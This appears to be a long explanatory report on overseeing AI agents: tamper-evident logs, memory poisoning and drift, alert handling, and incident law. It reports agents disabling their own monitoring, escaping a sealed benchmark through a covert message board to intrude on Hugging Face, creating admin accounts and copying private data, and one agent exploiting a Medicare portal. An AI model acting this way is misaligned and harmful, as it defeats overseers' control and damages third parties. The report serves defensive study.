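Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes OpenAI's remedies. OpenAI already required an automatic reviewer for all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and has now told the reviewer specifically to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work that its agents launch. Software would automatically stop any work that did not meet this requirement. To investigate the cause, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, rerun agents from the same point to see how their choices vary, and examine the models' internal activations.

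### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A false denial does less damage when investigators have a record that the agent could not change. The retailer could build one for payments as follows:

1. A separate program, the gateway, stands between the payment agent and the payment service. Only the gateway has the password for the service, so the agent can't pay anyone without passing through it.
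2. The gateway writes down each request and result itself. It also labels the source of each item, because a label that arrives inside a document or a tool's output could be fake.
3. The log is append-only: the gateway can add entries, but neither it nor the agent can change or delete them. The staff who run the agents can read the log but not write to it.
4. The gateway signs each entry with a secret key that the agent never holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since.
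5. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, which links the entries into a hash chain.
6. At regular intervals, the gateway sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company.

The retailer has to test these permissions as well as write them down, since MemClaw's access rules had a gap that its developers found only by trying forbidden requests. A signature identifies the key that signed an entry but doesn't show whether the entry is true. In a banking test on a deliberately vulnerable set-up, Ouyang and Hou found that signatures alone failed on all six pairs of tasks, the same result as with no protection.

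### A three-entry hash chain

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a real one, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. If *H* is the function and *c*ᵢ the content of entry *i*, its fingerprint is

*f*ᵢ = *H*(*f*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ),

so each fingerprint depends on all the entries so far. A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the amount in the entry, and keep the last two digits, starting from 0.

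| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager approves £60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | The payment agent sends £60 | 60 | 40 (from 3 × 60 + 60 = 240) |
| 3 | The order is refunded, £60 | 40 | 80 (from 3 × 40 + 60 = 180) |

If someone later changes the payment in entry 2 to £50, the fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 30 (from 230). Entry 3 still stores 40, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. A careful forger would also replace the 40 in entry 3 with 30. That would change the fingerprint of entry 3 from 80 to 50, but no later entry stores that fingerprint, so the log would look consistent. Only someone who had kept the 80 elsewhere could prove the change, which is why the gateway sends fingerprints outside the company.

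Suppose that entry 1 was false when the gateway wrote it, because the payment agent had copied a manager's name from an earlier case. The fingerprints are still 60, 40 and 80, and the chain passes every check. It would also pass if the agent had bypassed the gateway and sent another £25 to a different account, because that payment would have no entry and the three existing entries would still link correctly.

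In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer of protection adds by simulating tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no successor. They then used a Merkle tree to combine every 100 entries under a single fingerprint, which revealed tampering with the last entry too. Neither layer could reveal an operator who shows two people different but internally consistent histories. The researchers could detect that only after publishing the combined fingerprints on a public blockchain.

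The protection adds little overhead. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and 512 bytes instead of 272. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, so a retailer with 5,000 refunds a day and ten events per refund would pay a little over a dollar a day. The retailer may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test alternatives, but they advise that write-once storage is enough for internal audits and that an agreed auditor or timestamping service may be simpler between two companies.

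Their recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, so a company that monitors reasoning has to protect those records separately. New entries can't be trusted once an attacker controls the machine. If the retailer deletes a trace's content after a week, the remaining fingerprint can prove that the record existed but can't show what it contained.

Attestation offers some protection against a tampered gateway. *AI Identity* (2026) describes hardware that runs code in a protected environment and produces evidence of which code is running there. An outside auditor could use that evidence to check that the retailer's gateway was an unmodified, published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this as future work and warn that an agent could still act through a channel outside the protected code.

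### Comparing the log with other systems

The retailer can find the forged approval and the missing payment by comparing the gateway's log with independent records from other systems. Suppose one day the log lists 5,000 payments and the bank lists 5,003. Software matches them by refund number, amount and card, and finds 4,998 pairs. Two payments in the log never left the bank, so the payment service may have reported success too early. Five payments in the bank's records have no entry in the log. Staff may have made some of them by hand, but any others bypassed the gateway.

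The same method works for approvals. If the log records that a manager approved a refund at 10:14, the staff system should show that the manager was logged in and pressed the button. The payment agent must not be able to write to that system, or it could forge both records. The agent also needs its own account at the bank, because otherwise nobody can tell its payments from the staff's.

Reconciliation covers only actions that another system records, so the retailer also needs the customer database to log every time an agent reads an address. Comparing the logs takes time, and a daily comparison would find the five payments only after the money had gone.

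### How many systems protect their traces

In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish traces that are only logged, traces that reveal tampering, and traces that come with attestation. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed do not mention tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. An operator could therefore edit or shorten a trace afterwards. That may be acceptable when engineers debug their own agents, but it is a problem when a customer or regulator has to rely on the trace.

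The finding covers only what the papers describe, so some products may have protections that their papers omit. The survey also covers only 71 works, and 17 of them are preprints without peer review, including several about observability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that a system's absence from their tables is not evidence that it doesn't exist. Agent Flight Recorder, for example, exists but is missing from the tables. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud service already offers similar checks for its own logs.

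Protection against tampering is easier to test than completeness. There is no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, because the missing part was never recorded. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test system that records everything, then checking how much of that record the ordinary trace contains.

### How memories drift, and a framework to stop it

A hash chain preserves a false note as faithfully as a true one, so shared memory needs checks on content as well. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). It addresses four groups of risks:

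| Group | What goes wrong | SSGM's main response |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeated summarising distorts facts; agents learn bad habits or drift from their instructions | Comparison with a log of the original observations |
| Validity | Agents store invented facts or act on outdated ones | Checks for contradictions; less weight for old items |
| Efficiency | Memory fills up and searches slow down | Better indexing and removal of old items |
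| Safety | Hostile content enters memory, or private items leak | Filters on writing, provenance and access limits |

Lam and colleagues illustrate drift with a user who says "I like mild spicy food". Several rounds of summarising each change the memory slightly, until it reads "loves very spicy food" and the agent recommends something the user can't eat.

SSGM puts software between the agent and its memory. Before a new item enters, a write gate compares it with a set of protected core facts and rejects it if the two contradict each other. When an agent searches memory, a read filter removes items that the agent may not see, items without a trusted source, and items that are no longer fresh. It measures freshness as

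*w* = exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*κ*),

where *t* is the time since an agent last successfully retrieved the item, *η* sets how quickly freshness fades, and *κ* sets the shape of the decline. If *κ* is 1 and *η* is 30 days, an item that nobody has used for 60 days has a freshness of about 0.14. Alongside the working memory, SSGM keeps an append-only log of the original observations. At intervals, the software compares the two and corrects the working memory.

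If each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, then *T* rewrites can add up to *Tε*. Correcting the record every *N* rewrites keeps the error below about *Nε*, plus whatever the correction misses. For 100 rewrites, correcting after every ten lowers the limit to about a tenth of what it would be without corrections. But Lam and colleagues assume that each correction leaves only a small, bounded error, which would be hard to achieve in software.

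Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a design, with three hypotheses and ways to test them, but report no experiments. They expect the checks to slow agents down, and they warn that a strict write gate could reject real changes, such as a customer's new address.

The retailer's cases suggest further weaknesses. The false note about Ms Khan's legal threat contradicts no core fact, so the write gate would let it in. The checklist with the wrong £500 limit would always count as fresh, because the payment agent reads it before every refund. Comparing the checklist with the original trade contract could still correct it, if the log kept the contract and the software detected the two missing words.

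### What false memories do to agents

Other researchers have measured the effects of false memories and of some protections that SSGM recommends. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, his own company's memory software, on a standard set of questions about long conversations. When false statements made up 1.2% of the stored items, the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. The false statements concerned the test questions, so the same number of random errors would presumably do much less damage.

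Aegis screens the content of every new item. In a separate test, this screen caught 83% of hidden instructions but blocked none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen would not solve the problem, because you usually can't tell that a statement is false from its text.

Provenance worked better, but only under some conditions. Aegis ranks items by how well they match a question and gives items from trusted sources an advantage. At the default setting, this advantage made no measurable difference because it could outweigh a gap in match scores of at most 0.175, and the false items led by 0.32. A larger advantage raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most untrusted items were harmless but the true answers came from trusted sources. When the true answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them and accuracy fell to 4%.

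A retailer that distrusted its customers' messages could ignore a report that card 1182 no longer works, which only the customer can provide. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved items come from each kind of source instead of changing their scores, but hasn't built this. Izgorodin, a software engineer, is seeking funds for an open test of how false memories spread in several products. He has no results yet, but predicts that provenance checks will reduce the spread without making agents less useful.

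Memory can also mislead if it loses track of who said what, even when every fact in it is true. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied memory software that condenses conversations into short notes. For example, an agent might suggest store credit to a customer, and the note might then record that the customer chose it. The researchers tested 49 combinations of a note-writing method and a model, and 48 produced notes that implied more authority than their sources had. The remaining combination stored none of the claims at issue.

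Zhan and colleagues then gave seven models notes that had lost their sources. The models took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases and the matching authorised action in 49.4%, so whether an action was authorised made almost no difference. Naming the source in the text of the note reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the note could authorise reduced them to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when the source was also named.

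These labels were correct because the researchers supplied them. In a further test, a model assigned the labels, and unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none. The agents completed 140 legitimate tasks, compared with 139 before. By the rule of three, the true rate of unauthorised actions could still be up to about 0.9%. That limit may be higher because the 350 cases came from only 50 original conversations.

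Labels of this kind establish a source's authority, but not whether what it says is true. A customer may be entitled to request a refund and still lie about the kettle being broken. Software also has to check an item's source before each sensitive action, as MemLineage does and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that provenance offers little protection when the model that wrote a memory is misaligned, and reports that auditing the content helped only partly.

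Good record-keeping can make agents perform worse if they read everything the retailer keeps. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which facts changed over time and agents could read every old version. Once earlier facts had reversed, those agents did worse than agents with no memory, while agents whose software withdrew contradicted items stayed accurate. The retailer should therefore keep "refund to card ending 1182" in its append-only log for investigators, but prevent the payment agent from retrieving it.

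## Whether warnings reach someone who can act

Even when the monitor is accurate and the log is trustworthy, an alert prevents no harm until someone reads it, understands it and stops the agent. If the retailer's monitor flags a forged approval at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the refund team doesn't open its inbox until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agents will have made about 13,000 more refunds in the meantime.

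Several incidents in 2026 tested whether warnings reach someone who can act. The two best documented involved OpenAI agents running in internal tests with fewer safeguards than the company's products have, so they are better evidence of how organisations handle warnings than of how often commercial agents misbehave. In preliminary experiments after the second incident, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when run with its products' instructions and software.

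### What happened in the known cases

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read program files and settings, and created a small test file. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

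The other, much larger incident happened while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they found that they could leave each other notes in Artifactory, a store of software packages, and make it fetch pages from the internet for them. Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran commands on dozens of its servers. Most of them already had the right answer, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

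| Case | When it happened | What first revealed it | When people acted | When those affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI's review of old runs, by 12 August | Services Australia began checking on 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September | OpenAI's email of 10 September, which staff read on 11 September |
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face's own security monitoring | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, and learned on 20 July that OpenAI's agents might be responsible |
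| Four accounts on four other services, during the Hugging Face intrusion | July | OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI began removing the agents' files from one service by 20 July; other dates not public | Dates not public |
| Software developers targeted by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's security exercise | July | AISI's security monitor, which flagged a network connection | AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert | No confirmed date |

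*Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

### Why the cases give no detection rate

Monitors raised the first alarm in two of the four cases, but they may not catch half of all incidents, because the table includes only cases that someone noticed. Suppose companies publish 20 incidents, 15 of which a monitor found. Monitors caught 75% of incidents if there were no others, but only 7.5% if another 180 went unnoticed, and the published list would be the same in both cases.

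Companies also choose what to publish. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and that current efforts depend heavily on news coverage. Journalists are more likely to cover an intrusion into a government website than a misdirected £60 refund.

Typical delays are probably even longer than those in the table, because a list compiled in December cannot include an incident from June 2026 that takes a year to surface. OpenAI's review of old runs could also find only the kinds of behaviour its reviewers searched for. The review covered billions of test and training runs, but its few discoveries do not give a rate of harm unless someone knows what share of harmful runs the search would detect.

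The cases are more useful for finding where warnings fail to lead to action. Someone has to notice the problem, judge how serious it is, stop the agent, undo what it did and tell the people affected.

### Signals that nobody connected

In the Medicare case, the first failure was detection. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion, and Jose and Thomas report that the government's investigation will examine why. OpenAI had a trace of the agent's run from the start, but up to 54 days passed before anyone at the company recognised what it contained. Its security team documented the breach only after the Hugging Face incident had prompted a wide search for misbehaviour.

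Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had warnings but did not connect them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and the service failed. Staff opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board. But the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand what it meant, so they let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

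Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff who handled the outage recognised a security problem and closed the weaknesses they knew about. They needed another team's observations from about six weeks earlier to see that agents were using the service to exchange notes and reach the internet.

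Hugging Face had a similar problem. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to software in which a language model sorts security signals and connects related ones. The company's fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), that report acknowledges that several layers of security software had raised signals, but that the company's systems did not connect them or raise their priority while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the software connected the signals late. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day.

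A shortage of plans for responding to warnings makes such failures more likely. In workshops held more than a year before the incidents, practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they were unsure what to do with the information when a monitor detects an anomaly or whether to report a model's behaviour through the same channels as ordinary security flaws.

Some runs deserve attention before anything has gone wrong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. A company could therefore prioritize alerts from long runs on tasks that no agent has finished. For the retailer, such tasks might be refunds that the payment service keeps rejecting.

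OpenAI says in its technical report that its current monitor of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve how well its reviews recognise this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

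### Stopping the agent

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. It was about unusual requests inside OpenAI's network involving Artifactory accounts, not the agents' activity at Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs soon afterwards, and on 20 July they blocked the test from running. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. Stopping every copy took ten days because the agents were running in many separate jobs, and OpenAI is now building tools to halt jobs by type of agent or test.

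The retailer's task is easier if all payments pass through a gateway, because staff can withdraw the payment agent's access there and stop every copy of it from sending money. Staff need to practise this and have the authority to do it without first finding a manager.

OpenAI has also changed the default response to an alert, which is usually to let the agent keep running until someone proves that it is doing harm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

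If both limits hold, a severe problem continues for about an hour after the monitor flags it. The agents averaged about 320 actions an hour on 11 July, but they needed nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. An hour's delay would have left time to prevent the worst of it.

Such a rule would often interrupt the agents' work needlessly if applied to alerts that are mostly false, as alerts about rare harms tend to be. The retailer could reserve it for a few conditions, such as a payment with no matching approval in the staff system, and let the agents keep working while staff review the other alerts. Hugging Face made a comparable change, so that a high-severity signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

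### Undoing the damage

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and disabled 311 software repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised machines.

Deleting accounts alone would not have worked, because earlier agents had left materials for forging administrator passes in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents that used a different OpenAI model and had taken no part in the original break-in found these materials and used them to gain administrator access again. A responder therefore has to find everything an agent stored where another agent could pick it up. Likewise, a false note in the retailer's shared memory can keep causing payments after the agent that wrote it has gone.

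Some effects are permanent. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, and noze reports that its review found no unauthorised changes to its published software. But agents had copied private data and put some of it in public datasets. Responders can delete the copies they know about, but they cannot undo the disclosure to anyone who downloaded one.

### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, three days after cutting off the agents, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence of a link, and made its involvement public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

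The Medicare warning took much longer. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It told ITPro that it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*). It sent the email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check, then spent several more days confirming the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. The public heard on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

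Both sides contributed to the delay, but OpenAI contributed more. An email about a "security vulnerability" looks like many others in such an inbox. An email whose subject line said that an OpenAI agent had already broken into the portal might have reached a senior official the same day. The retailer can avoid a similar delay by agreeing on a named incident contact with its model vendor, payment service and bank, and by testing that contact before an incident.

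Much less is known about the other organisations. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. They only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services, but it did not name them all or say when it had told them.

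### Who holds which records

For about a day in July, Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating the same events without knowing it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the first disclosure as the victim's view, to which OpenAI added what Hugging Face could not know. Records of an agent's work usually sit with several organisations:

| Holder | Records in the kettle refund | Records in the Hugging Face intrusion |
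|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that went to and from the model, for as long as the vendor keeps it, and the model's full reasoning | OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages |
| Deployer | The scaffold's trace, the shared memory and the staff approval | Also OpenAI, because it ran the agents itself |
| Tool provider | The payment service's log of requests | An outside code-running service had the commands that agents sent through it |
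| System acted upon | The bank's account records | Hugging Face had the activity on its own servers |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's explanation of how it reconstructed the attack. Investigators recovered the agents' logs from the outside code-running service, matched them to commands, and compared these with Hugging Face's own logs. Neither set of logs was enough alone. The agents had split and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the agents' encryption key.

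Hosted AI models refused to analyse the logs for the investigators because the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A retailer that plans to use a model to investigate its agents should test beforehand whether the model will analyse attack logs.

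The two companies found the link by comparing details. Credentials that OpenAI recovered from the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Trace identifiers would not have helped much, because an agent that breaks into a server has no reason to supply one.

OpenAI held both the model's records and the scaffold's, but with an ordinary commercial agent these belong to different companies. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers do not know how customers use a model unless the deployer monitors its use and shares what it finds. Deployers also lack information, and told NIST that they cannot see what outside applications do with their data. Even within one organisation, logs from many machines can be hard to combine, because delays between the machines make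 it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same moment.

The retailer can reduce these gaps through its contracts. It could require the vendor to keep the refund agents' inputs and outputs for 90 days and hand them over after an incident. It could also require the payment service to store the refund number with each request. Such terms are easier to get before an incident, because afterwards the vendor may be worried about liability.

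### Privacy and what averages hide

The search that uncovered the Medicare breach covered OpenAI's own tests, so the company could read the transcripts without intruding on customers' privacy. In real use, a refund conversation may contain an address, a card number or the reason someone was in hospital when the parcel arrived. Rao and colleagues cite privacy commitments to business customers, and laws against sharing personal data without consent, as obstacles to passing activity logs between organisations. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions can still identify its user.

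Clio is meant to let Anthropic's staff learn from conversations without reading them. A model summarises each conversation. The software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has a model describe each remaining group without private details. Staff see each group's description, such as "requests for refunds on damaged kitchen goods", and the number of conversations in it. Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of accounts that produced spam, which can be hard to recognise from one conversation.

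In 2025 Anthropic described a related method for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, so that staff can decide what to review. Rao and colleagues also mention a 2025 OpenAI study of ChatGPT use as an example of publishing only combined results.

Grouping protects people by hiding individual cases, but it can also hide harmful ones. The retailer handles about 150,000 refunds a month. If one in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, those 15 refunds will be spread across large groups with ordinary descriptions, and no group will look unusual. If the agents instead mishandled 2,000 refunds for one brand of kettle, a group of complaints about that brand might stand out.

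The description also depends on what the software summarises. A summary of the Medicare agent's assignment would have been "research on public medical spending", which is accurate but gives no hint of a break-in. A summary of its actions would have been more likely to reveal the break-in, but the run would still have been one among billions, and software that discards small groups could have dropped it. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and say that Clio cannot definitively establish what a user intended.

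A company can use both approaches. Software can check every run for specific dangers, such as commands sent to an outside server, while staff see only group descriptions by default. When a check raises an alert, an authorised reviewer opens that run, and the system records who read it and why. Reviewers then read few customers' runs, but the company relies on the software to recognise the harm.

### What the law requires

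Most new laws on AI incidents apply to the companies that develop the largest models. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Law | Who it covers | Records and monitoring | Incident reports | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Automatic logs, which both must keep for at least six months where they control them; both must monitor the system in use | Provider tells the authorities within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, sooner for the gravest; deployer tells the provider immediately | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
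| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers | Must assess and reduce risks, and track serious incidents | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Large developers publish a safety framework | 15 days for a critical safety incident; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
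| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two states, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Similar to the other two states | Start of 2027 |

Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems cover ordinary deployers of agents, and only for certain uses, such as judging creditworthiness or sorting job applications. Handling refunds is not one of those uses, so none of these laws would require the retailer to keep traces of the kettle refund or report what went wrong.

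Data protection law applies much more widely. If the retailer's agent sent customers' addresses to a stranger, UK and EU rules would require the retailer to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, the retailer would also have to tell the customers. The same law limits how much personal data a company may keep and for how long, so the retailer cannot store every trace forever in case it proves useful.

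California's law was in force during both OpenAI incidents, but it may not have required a report of either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Medicare breach probably falls outside the definition, and lawyers could argue either way about the Hugging Face incident.

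A short deadline also helps only after the developer discovers a breach, so New York's 72-hour limit would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. It could have shortened the 29 days between the internal record of 12 August and the email, but only if the breach had counted as reportable. The state laws require developers to report to government offices, but not to tell the owner of the system that their agent entered. Australia's government plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027.

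### What outside assessors can now see

One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI, investigate how its models had behaved. The two groups published their own report on 26 August. The investigation covered one incident, but two later arrangements give outsiders continuing access.

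On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

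An assessor with this kind of access could check, for example, who received the warnings in late May and why they did not reach the people handling the outage, which the public record of the July incident leaves unclear. OpenAI's four assessors could do this only if incident response falls within the agreed scope, while METR's staff at Anthropic should be able to follow an alert much as an employee would. Both arrangements cover only the developers' own work, so they give no outsider access to the retailer's traces, complaints or alert inbox.
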